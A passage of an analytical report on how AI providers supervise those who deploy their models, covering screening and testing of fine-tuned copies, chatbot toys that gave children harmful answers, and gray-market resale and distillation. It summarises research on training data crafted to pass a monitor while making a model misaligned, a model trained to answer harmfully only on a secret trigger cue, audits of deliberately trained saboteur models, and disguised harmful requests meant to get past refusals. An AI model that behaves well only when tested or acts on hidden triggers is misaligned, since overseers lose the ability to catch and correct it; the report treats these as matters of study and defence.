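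Screening works well against openly harmful data. On Azure, Microsoft screens training files automatically and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. The customer learns which categories caused the failure, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't pay for the job. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested two classifiers on 400 answers from each of many training sets. The classifiers flagged 75.8 to 99 per cent of the answers in sets of bad medical and financial advice. In sets that taught the model false facts, they flagged at most nine of the 400, although some of those sets made the model misaligned.

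In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's own and still made a small research model misaligned, so screening data is not enough on its own. They deliberately made the contest one-sided, so the result is weak evidence of how often a real customer would succeed.

Screening also stops honest customers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, one developer complained that OpenAI had rejected clean files as unsafe without explaining why, and another complained that a dataset could pass one month and fail the next. Stricter screening would produce more such rejections, and it requires the provider to inspect data that a hospital or bank may be reluctant to show anyone.

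Testing the trained copy has an advantage over reading the data, because it works even when nobody can explain the change. After the Alpaca training, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to about 105 of the 330 requests, up from about 18, and an increase that large is hard to miss. Microsoft runs such a test after training and before the customer can deploy the copy.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, of whether Anthropic's audit could recognise models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of two benign models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and five models are too few to estimate how often an audit would fail.

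The result also depends on the questions. Evans noted that the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, so it could pass a test that only counts refusals. Qi and colleagues showed that a customer can also deliberately train a model to behave well in a test. One of their models gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 per cent of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3 per cent of requests containing a cue that only the trainer knew.

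Rare failures are hard to find even when nobody is hiding them. If a fine-tuned copy answers one harmful request in 1,000, a test with 330 harmful requests has about a 28 per cent chance of finding a single failure. The provider would need about 3,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance. It can run a test of that size for a large partner, and probably for every partner if the test is automatic.

Tests can go wrong in the other direction too. A developer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a fine-tuned model had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although it was trained on the same data with the same settings as one that had passed. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI then released an update to prevent this.

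Monitoring a fine-tuned model in use can catch problems that the tests missed, since real users ask questions that no tester thought of. The provider can use the same classifiers that scan ordinary API traffic. Because the fine-tuned copy has its own name, the provider can also see whether the classifiers flag its answers more often than those of the base model doing similar work. But this monitoring finds a harmful answer only after somebody has received it. The model's developer may also have no data to compare if a cloud platform hosts the copy or the customer has an exemption from logging.

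Deleting the fine-tuned model stops further use at once, because the provider or platform holds the only copy. A partner that had received the weights could ignore an order to delete them. Even after deletion, though, the partner still has its training examples and can use them to fine-tune an open-weight model.

### Harm without bad faith

A hospital that accidentally weakens a model's refusals during fine-tuning is not knowingly breaking a promise. A written term can make the hospital responsible for the outcome, and a good relationship can make it quick to report a problem, but neither helps it notice the change.

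Formal terms can still help if they set out who is responsible for testing. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model for a school tutoring app and should not assume the original safeguards remain. A contract could require the company to pass a particular test before launch and again after each new round of training. Repeating the test matters on Azure, where a customer can fine-tune a copy that it has already fine-tuned, because an earlier result is weak evidence about the new copy. Such a requirement is more a coordination clause than a control clause, and coordination clauses did less damage to goodwill than control clauses in the studies of disputes between firms.

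The provider also has to decide what happens when a fine-tuned model fails a test. If the contract treats every failure as a breach, the partner has a reason to test as little as possible. If the provider instead refuses to deploy the model but doesn't punish the partner, users are protected equally well and the partner has no reason to hide a result.

### Does a close partnership make joint testing easier?

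The provider knows how to test a model and can learn from the partner what users will ask. The hospital has the instructions that it will put before every conversation, and its staff can supply typical questions. Changes from fine-tuning may appear only when prompts resemble the training data, as Clarke and colleagues found. A standard test could therefore miss them, but one that includes the hospital's instructions would be more likely to catch them.

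Engineers who have worked together for a year will probably find it easier to agree on who writes the questions, who reads the answers and who can delay the launch. The nearest evidence is about developers' own models, not partners' copies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three Anthropic models as part of a continuing collaboration and received one of them before its release. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for the same customers, also assessed each other's models in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. So a close relationship may help less than a shared interest in the result.

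A close relationship can also weaken a provider's checks, because its sales staff may want a valued partner's launch to go ahead as much as the partner does. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported honestly only when the plants stopped choosing and paying them. People whose pay does not depend on the partner's account should decide whether a fine-tuned copy passes.

Confidentiality is the more practical obstacle. A hospital cannot simply hand over its patients' questions. It could invent similar ones, or run the provider's test itself and report the score. If it reports the score, the provider is again relying on the hospital's word, unless the provider repeats part of the test on the copy of the model it hosts. The provider can do this without seeing any patient records, but not if it has given the hospital the weights.

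## Outside tests of developer vetting: AI toys

Toys that hold conversations give outsiders an unusually easy way to check how well providers supervise deployers. Anyone can buy one, talk to it and compare its answers with the provider's rules. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has done this since 2025, and has also applied for developer access under the name of a made-up toy company.

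### The Kumma bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), PIRG's annual survey of the toy market, covered toys with AI chatbots for the first time. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy had built on an OpenAI model. According to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a fire, advised on where to find pills and discussed sexual fetishes at length. PIRG's researchers held these conversations, so the findings show what a child could have heard but not how often any child heard it.

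OpenAI suspended FoloToy that same month for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy also briefly stopped selling all its products. The suspension was quick, but it followed a report by outsiders who had bought the bear and talked to it.

Harding (2025) reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* that Kumma was back on sale by 12 December. PIRG said FoloToy had changed the bear after an internal safety audit, according to The National (2025).

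It is unclear which model the bear used after its return. In early 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy's claim may be false, or that the company may have opened a new account under another name or be running one of OpenAI's open-weight models. If it is running an open-weight model, its claim is also false, because GPT-5.1 isn't one. FoloToy might also have bought access through a cloud platform or another company, in which case both statements could be true.

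OpenAI could have investigated this cheaply. An employee could buy a bear, say a nonsense phrase to it and search the API logs for that phrase. A match would identify the account. No match would mean the bear was using another company's model, a cloud platform or an account whose content OpenAI does not log.

If FoloToy did get around the ban, the suspension did little more than make it open another account. If it switched to a rival's model instead, the ban worked as intended for OpenAI, but the safety of the children who used the bear then depended on the new provider's rules and FoloToy's own filters.

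### Signing up as a toy company

PIRG next tested whether a provider would ask a toy maker any questions before selling it access, and published the results on 2 March 2026. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the researchers applied to OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." They gave an email address and a credit card number and ticked a box to accept the terms.

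PIRG found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions". Anthropic asked how the applicants intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

Accounts of the test differ on Anthropic. Some describe all five companies as having done no substantial vetting, while Landymore, who gives the fullest account, clearly separates Anthropic from the others. They probably differ on what counts as vetting, since asking a question does little to screen out a dishonest applicant unless somebody checks the answer.

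Asking customers whether their product is for children has some use even if no one checks the answers. R.J. Cross, who directs PIRG's work on online life and co-wrote the report, said that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. With that list, a provider could send those customers its rules on minors, apply stricter filters to their traffic and buy a few of their products to test. A toy maker that lied to stay off the list would also find it hard to present a later failure as an oversight.

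Providers have other ways to spot such customers. A search of new accounts for words such as "toy" would have found "PIRG AI Toy Inc." A provider that can see a deployer's requests can also see its instructions to the model. Instructions to play a friendly bear talking to a four-year-old would show that the product is for children, without the provider having to ask.

The test is good evidence about the sign-up process, even though PIRG made only a handful of applications. Companies generally show every new customer the same form, so one application shows most of what the form asked at the time. The test is much weaker evidence about the rest of a provider's supervision. The researchers did not put a toy on the market, so they could not learn whether monitoring would have caught it after a month of conversations with children. The test also does not measure how many real toy makers follow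 the rules.

It also covered only one kind of product. Providers ask far more of customers who want looser cybersecurity safeguards, so easy sign-up for a toy maker doesn't mean they vet nobody. Toy makers may also respond better to questions than scammers would. Most presumably want to sell toys that parents like, and their failures look more like the carelessness of the homework company in the earlier example than fraud.

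### What the rules allow

OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18. These limits don't automatically apply to products that other companies build on the same models, so a child too young for ChatGPT may talk to an OpenAI model through a plush rabbit.

Google forbids developers to use its AI in products intended for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use Google's Gemini models. If those claims are true, each toy breaks Google's rules. PIRG also found more than 20 toys said to run on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI allows children's toys and holds the manufacturers responsible for keeping minors safe. Those toys break its rules only if they expose children to harmful content or otherwise fail to keep them safe. Anthropic also permits products for minors if the deployer meets extra requirements.

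OpenAI told PIRG that all developers must follow its strict policies protecting minors, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. Park (2026), PIRG's president, objected to letting AI companies "outsource something as important as child safety" to companies the public knows nothing about. Cross found it inconsistent that companies with no child-safe version of their own chatbots would let anyone with a credit card build one.

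OpenAI's position is defensible in principle, because a toy maker can limit its product to stories and spelling games, as a general chatbot cannot, and it knows the age of the children it sells to. But the toy maker has to use these advantages to protect children, and a provider that asks no questions at sign-up cannot know whether it has the skill or the intention to do so.

A ban like Google's is simpler to enforce, because Google would only have to establish whether a product is for children, not whether it is safe. PIRG found the five toys online, which suggests that Google was not looking very hard.

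### Alilo and the missing account

In December 2025 PIRG reported on another toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. According to Futurism, the bunny cost $84.99, was meant for children aged three and up, and supposedly ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It defined "kink" when a researcher asked, then introduced new sexual concepts unprompted.

Harding reported that OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. The bunny could still have been running on an OpenAI model, because Alilo could have bought a ready-made chatbot from a supplier with its own OpenAI account, used a cloud platform or registered under another name. The domain is a poor test, because the toy's requests would come from whichever company's servers handled the conversation. The claim about GPT-4o mini could also be false.

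If a supplier sits between OpenAI and Alilo, OpenAI's written terms bind the supplier, and Alilo may never have agreed to any of them. Alilo would also have no relationship with OpenAI to protect by behaving well. OpenAI could close the supplier's account, but that might also silence toys from other makers that had done nothing wrong. It could instead require the supplier to drop Alilo, but it would first have to identify the supplier.

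Under OpenAI's November 2026 rule on resale, a supplier that passes toy makers' requests straight to OpenAI would probably need advance approval, but one that sells a finished chatbot with its own instructions and filters might not.

Parents and testers have even less information. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter in which experts and organisations complain that toy companies often don't disclose which models they use. The maker of a plush cat called Contixo AI Pixie-Paw advertises that the toy runs on ChatGPT, but nobody has been able to establish the exact model, according to SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site. If toys had a label naming the model and the company that holds the account, parents could complain to the provider that could act, and the provider could check the label against its own records.

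### The retest in 2026

PIRG tested seven AI toys for its November 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first test, but its bunny failed again. It gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags. GoLabs' AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives, but Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

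The company that OpenAI publicly suspended therefore improved, while the one that OpenAI could not find among its customers did not. This would be expected if the threat of losing access matters, but two toys are far too few to prove it. FoloToy also faced heavy bad publicity, paused sales and may have changed models, any of which could explain why the bear did better.

The safeguards on the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on. A short test before launch could miss this, and so could a filter that judges each answer separately. To catch it, a provider or toy maker would have to test conversations about as long as the ones children have with the toys.

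Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews media and technology for families, found that 27 per cent of the answers it got from AI toys were inappropriate for children, although every toy it tested had safeguards on sensitive topics. Because that figure depends on what the testers asked, it cannot show how often a child would hear something harmful in ordinary conversation. It does show that the presence of safeguards is weak evidence of their quality.

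Journalists at NBC News found similar problems in November 2026. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Contixo cat, which its maker advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three, described gang rape and mass executions when the journalists asked it about historical atrocities. Few three-year-olds would ask about that subject.

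Cross was still complaining in November 2026 that AI companies left safety to "unvetted third parties". Any changes the providers had made since March had not satisfied the group that ran the sign-up test.

### Retailers and lawmakers step in

Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the Contixo cat from their online stores after NBC contacted them. On 23 November more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon then began removing AI toys from brands it had not approved, according to *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). To be approved, a brand must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, obtain parents' consent where the law requires it, and let parents control their child's activity and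 data.

PIRG had found that most AI providers lacked this kind of advance check. A retailer is well placed to carry it out because it can test the finished toy, including the filters and instructions that the toy maker added, without knowing which model is inside or how many suppliers were involved. A ban from Amazon is also likely to hurt a toy maker more than a ban from one AI provider, because the toy maker can replace a model more easily than a shop with so many customers.

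Amazon's check may still be crude. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists Miko among the removed brands, although Miko says PIRG had named it as having the most consistent safeguards. Fairplay, the advocacy group that helped lead the campaign, said Amazon had missed a few toys and eBay had not taken similar action. Some sellers had also advertised toys for children aged three and up but entered an age range of 16 to 18 elsewhere in the listing, which could defeat a check that relies on what sellers enter.

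Removing a toy from shops does not recall the ones families already own. If those toys are cloud-based, the provider can still stop them from answering by closing the right account.

Governments have mostly regulated the toys and their makers. In a letter of 12 March, US senators urged the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, to act on AI toys because they were concerned about the toys' answers and the data they collect through cameras and microphones (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). In November the British government began investigating a plush bunny after a campaign group reported that it gave sexualised replies to an adult who spoke as a young child. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that campaigners had found at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

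California and New York went further and temporarily banned some of these products. California's four-year ban on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban covers certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under and starts on 22 February 2027. Amazon has said it won't sell the toys in California once the state's law takes effect, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. The European Union instead requires makers of connected toys to assess the risks to children's mental health.

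A ban on sales works even when nobody can trace the model, so it still applies to a toy maker whose model supplier is hidden. But it applies equally to careful and careless toy makers, and for four or five years neither can sell a toy the ban covers, however well the toy performs in tests.

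## Unauthorised resale: studies of the gray market in model access

OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access to their models in China, where a large resale trade has developed. A reseller runs accounts registered abroad, forwards its customers' requests through them and sends back the answers, so the provider sees only the reseller.

### Sellers, buyers and prices

Six of the roughly 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell gray-market model access, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who advertise openly on the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram and take payment in yuan. The South Korean columnist 안광섭 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓* ("China's Token Gray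 Market"), relays an estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of sellers, though nobody seems to have counted them.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the buyers, along with companies and smaller resellers who buy in bulk. Qian relied partly on informal conversations, so the list does not show how common each type of buyer is. A student who debugs homework through a reseller breaks Anthropic's rules but harms nobody, so this is not misuse in the sense used here. The danger comes from other customers who share the reseller's accounts.

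Qian found that a dollar's worth of Claude usage typically sold for about one yuan, roughly 14 per cent of the official price at seven yuan to the dollar. Some sellers charge much less. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, compared 49 services and found that the cheapest had a median discount of 97.8 per cent. One advertised package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $60.

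Chinese developers explain these prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", which refers to three ways resellers can profit. The first is using access that costs them little, such as free trial credit, a flat-rate subscription split among many buyers, or an account paid for with a stolen card. The second is charging buyers for an expensive model but giving them answers from a cheaper one. The third is selling customers' conversations, which other companies can use to train models. In May 2026 Qian could not confirm that resellers were selling conversations systematically. In September, Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors.

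### An audit of what buyers receive

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether resellers deliver the models they advertise. They found the services through academic papers, because researchers often publish their code, which contains the address it sends requests to. Among papers accepted at the 2024 ICLR and ACL conferences, 2,113 had published code. Ninety-two of these projects used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one unofficial service. Zhang and colleagues then searched GitHub for the same addresses, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until they found nothing new.

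The study counted a service only if it sold access through its own accounts, did not disclose its source and served regions that the model's developer excludes. This left out cloud platforms such as Azure and companies such as OpenRouter that openly route requests to several providers. It identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

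Fifteen of the 17 services were run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. Most of the researchers who used these services for their papers worked in places such as China, where they could not buy access officially. Zhang and colleagues do not treat this use as misconduct in itself.

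Zhang and colleagues tested only three services, which they call A, E and H, although Qian and 안광섭 both describe the audit as covering all 17. They chose popular services that sold the models they wanted to compare. Between September and December 2025 they bought access to eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models from each service, which gave them 24 offers to test. They put the same questions to each offer and to the model's official API, and averaged three runs. The table shows how far the resold models fell short.

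| | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of accuracy, mathematics and science | 9.8 points | 2.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Average loss of accuracy, medicine and law | 17.0 points | 15.7 points | 14.8 points |
| Models that failed the identity test, out of 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Some failures were much larger than these averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three services. The largest gap was 47 percentage points. On competition mathematics, service A's versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model scored about 40 points below the official versions. Other offers were sound, and service E's GPT-5 mini did slightly better than the official version on one set of science questions.

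For the identity test, Zhang and colleagues sent each offer a fixed set of prompts and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 offers most resembled a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but only loosely. To check the method, the researchers ran it on services they had set up themselves, and it wrongly flagged honest services 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest offers would produce fewer than one failure on average, so error is unlikely to explain eleven mismatches.

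The models that services A and E sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. Service H's GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model. Service A's Gemini 2.0 Flash instead resembled the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the service charged about seven times the official price for it. Such matches are strong evidence, but not proof, of which model is answering.

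Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services despite its very low medical scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services used the real model but reduced its reasoning before answering, which makes each answer cheaper. The services' nearly identical scores might also mean that they shared a supplier, but the audit could not establish this.

The safety results were unpredictable. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests, disguised in four ways meant to get past a model's refusals, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. When the disguise scrambled the text, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, perhaps because the weakened model was worse at working out what the text asked for. Under a different disguise, service A's GPT-5 mini scored 0.05 and the official one 0.01, both close to zero.

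The audit therefore gives little reason to think that resold models are generally more dangerous. A more immediate problem is that a researcher who tests a model's safety through a reseller may unknowingly publish results about a different model. Customers may also blame providers for a reseller's bad answers.

Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and lost accuracy across the 24 offers, though the sample is small for such a test. If buyers cannot recognise an honest reseller, they have little reason to pay it more, and fraud could eventually shrink the market. But some websites now test resellers for substituted models, and some resellers display badges saying that they passed. Reliable tests would make the gray market more attractive. Zhang and colleagues want providers to offer a simple way to verify a model's identity, which would protect researchers but might also help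 resellers prove that they sell the real model.

The audit did not test Claude, the model that appears most often in reports on the Chinese market. It also found the services it tested through academic papers, so they may differ from those that programmers use.

### Copying a model through false accounts

Resellers also serve companies that want to copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Distillation is legitimate when the model's owner agrees, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026).

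In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a business. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers.

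Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. A single prompt asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

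The September report described much larger campaigns. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. That peak works out to roughly 850 a day per account, which is a lot for one person but not for a company's software. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi.

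According to Anthropic, MiniMax had also set up its own resale service through a shell company with no visible link to its owner. The service sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic concluded that MiniMax wanted the customers' conversations. Moonshot secretly sent its own customers' questions to Claude, and people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model received Claude's answers. Over ten days it passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts.

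Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind its figures. Others have made similar accusations. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In September, three American agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies may have relied partly on the providers' own data, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation. The Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Anthropic had no evidence that the Chinese government had coordinated the February campaigns, according to Fox News.

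### Other customers behind the same accounts

Resale can also hide customers whose activity endangers outsiders. In one case from Anthropic's September report, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude for about an hour to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-linked laboratory. Because the proposed work aimed to weaken a virus, Claude helped and the filters did not block the request. A provider would normally judge such a request partly by who was asking, but Anthropic could not learn that from the account.

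In another case, a Chinese studio used resellers to run more than 20 dating apps. Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The apps claimed that everyone was human. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, so no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic noted that it often catches such accounts through its general search for reseller networks. Searching for resellers can therefore expose fraud that reading the conversations would miss.

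Honest deployers can become a source of resold access without knowing it. Lenhard, a former engineer on a service that connects businesses to AI models, recalls that abusers exploited first its free credit and then its customer-support chatbot. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has avoided putting his own AI applications online for fear of large bills, and points out that resellers now profit from finding unprotected ones. He wants providers to let customers set a strict spending limit on each API key. This would protect deployers and reduce what thieves could resell, with no disadvantage to honest customers.

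### Why terms and bans have so little effect

A reseller that signs up under a false name can ignore both the terms and the penalties. A ban costs it only the price of another account, which is k in the compliance condition.

The trade is also hard to shut down because few participants run more than one or two parts of it. Qian describes suppliers who provide accounts, operators who forward requests, and retailers who find customers. If Anthropic closes one operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and another operator can take over within hours.

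Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 stops subsidiaries that disclose who owns them, but not MiniMax's shell company, which did not disclose its owner. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relays a report that resellers have set up shell companies in several regions to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. The report reached IANS through two other news outlets, so it needs confirmation. If it is accurate, a provider may not know who its customer is even when the two have negotiated a contract.

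Resellers also spread their accounts across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms, so a ban in one place leaves the others working. Anthropic now shares technical signs of these networks with cloud companies and other AI developers. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Anthropic tries to trace a group of accounts to one organisation and ban them together, which should hurt the reseller more than losing them one at a time.

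Deployers can help model developers enforce access restrictions because they know more about their own users. Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, blocked developers in China from using American models, according to a headline from The Information. A reseller would not do this, since those developers are its customers.

Providers can also make the access less valuable to resellers and copiers. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before answering, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of its Fable model and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they considered less protected. A determined copier can therefore move to another capable model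 with weaker safeguards.

### For and against identity checks

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used identity checks that require a government identity document and a live photograph. It can demand a check when it suspects resale or use from a barred country, and it bans accounts that fail.

The case for identity checks is that they burden resellers, who need thousands of accounts, more than honest customers, who need one. A check that takes an honest customer ten minutes takes a reseller at least that long for every account, and the reseller may also have to pay for each usable identity. The checks also produce evidence, since a company that repeatedly presents the same documents reveals that its accounts are connected.

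Qian argues that each new control has created a market for ways around it. Identity checks raise demand for other people's documents and faces, often from poorer countries, and criminals can reuse these for financial fraud long after the AI account has closed. The provider doesn't bear that harm, so it has little reason to consider it when deciding how strict to be.

Strict checks can also push users toward resellers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Chinese users frequently complain of losing Claude accounts without warning, and links this to the growth of the underground trade. These users were breaking Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic could at least follow what each person did while they had separate accounts. If they move to a reseller, their requests mix with everyone else's, and the reseller may keep their conversations. Strict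 checks also require honest customers in permitted countries to hand over personal documents, and some will be wrongly refused or unable to produce the right ones.

The best approach is probably to reserve identity checks for accounts that look suspicious or want riskier capabilities, and to limit how much a new account can use. Suppose an identity that passes the check costs a reseller $50, and the usage costs it nothing because it pays with a stolen card. If it resells at 10 per cent of the official price, a $100 usage limit makes resale unprofitable because each account brings in only $10, but a $1,000 limit does not, because each account brings in $100. If the reseller also sells its customers' conversations, each account is worth more, so the limit has to be lower.

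### Prices, lawful access and the authorities

Providers' own pricing creates some of the opportunity for resale. For example, a $200 monthly subscription might allow usage worth $2,000 at API prices. A reseller that sells all of it at 15 per cent of the API price takes in $300 and makes $100. If the provider halves the allowance, or detects the reseller and closes the account after two weeks, the reseller takes in only $150 and loses $50. A smaller allowance would also affect honest heavy users, so faster detection is better if the provider can manage it. Cutting API prices would do less, because resellers that use stolen access or sell their customers' conversations can still charge almost nothing.

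Some demand would disappear if buyers had a lawful alternative. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper access for academics, sponsored research access, and collaborations in which a co-author in a permitted country runs the tests. These would help researchers but not the programmers and companies in China that providers deliberately exclude. Those customers could use an open-weight model, but many presumably buy from resellers because they think Claude is better.

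Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers. The shell companies that sign contracts in the United States are the easiest targets because they have to deal with American firms, while sellers inside China are much harder to reach. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing such payments, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Even if the authorities blocked those payments, the services could still accept conventional currency, including through the Chinese payment apps WeChat and Alipay.

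The Chinese government could do far more, but it has shown little interest. Qian notes that selling AI services without registration is illegal in China, though most small resellers go unpunished. The government objected much more strongly once Chinese data was leaving the country. Anthropic found surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites, among the requests that Moonshot sent to Claude. According to 안광섭, who discloses that he is a business partner of MiniMax, China's internet regulator then questioned all seven companies Anthropic had named. It later narrowed its inquiry to DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two that had secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude. By early October it had not decided on any punishment.

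## Case reports: disputes between providers and large partners

A large partner has a negotiated contract, a well-known product and staff who know the provider's engineers, so it can't abandon a banned account and reappear under another name, as a gray-market reseller does. Providers and large partners usually settle disputes privately, but a few have become public. In 2025 Anthropic reduced access for Windsurf, a coding tool. In February 2026 the US government tried to punish Anthropic for limiting the military's use of Claude. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, another coding tool.

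These cases are a poor sample of large partnerships. They involve famous companies, and each side gave its own account while it was still bargaining or suing. Partners that renewed their contracts without trouble or left quietly don't appear. If a provider knew a profitable partner was letting fraudsters in and did nothing, that wouldn't appear either, since neither firm would have any reason to complain. The cases can show how contracts and trust work during a dispute, but not how often large partners misuse models.

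### Cursor's new owner

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. Its maker, Anysphere, was one of OpenAI's first customers, and the two had worked together for nearly four years.

In April 2026 Cursor agreed to train models with help from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, two months earlier. Under the agreement, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June SpaceX chose to buy Cursor, paying in its own stock. Fortune (2026) quoted SpaceX's statement that the two companies had already been training a model together for months. They released Grok 4.5 together in July, and the purchase closed on 14 August.

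Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed to cut off Cursor's access on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed. Until then Cursor could keep using the models it had, but OpenAI would not supply new ones, including its forthcoming Astra.

OpenAI cited two past breaches, neither by Cursor. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk's takeover, and that Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Forbes report that OpenAI cites for the admission describes xAI training its models on OpenAI's data. Beam AI, a software vendor, quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying, "It boils down to trust." OpenAI also said that as its models became more capable, it had a greater duty to make sure customers used Astra within its terms.

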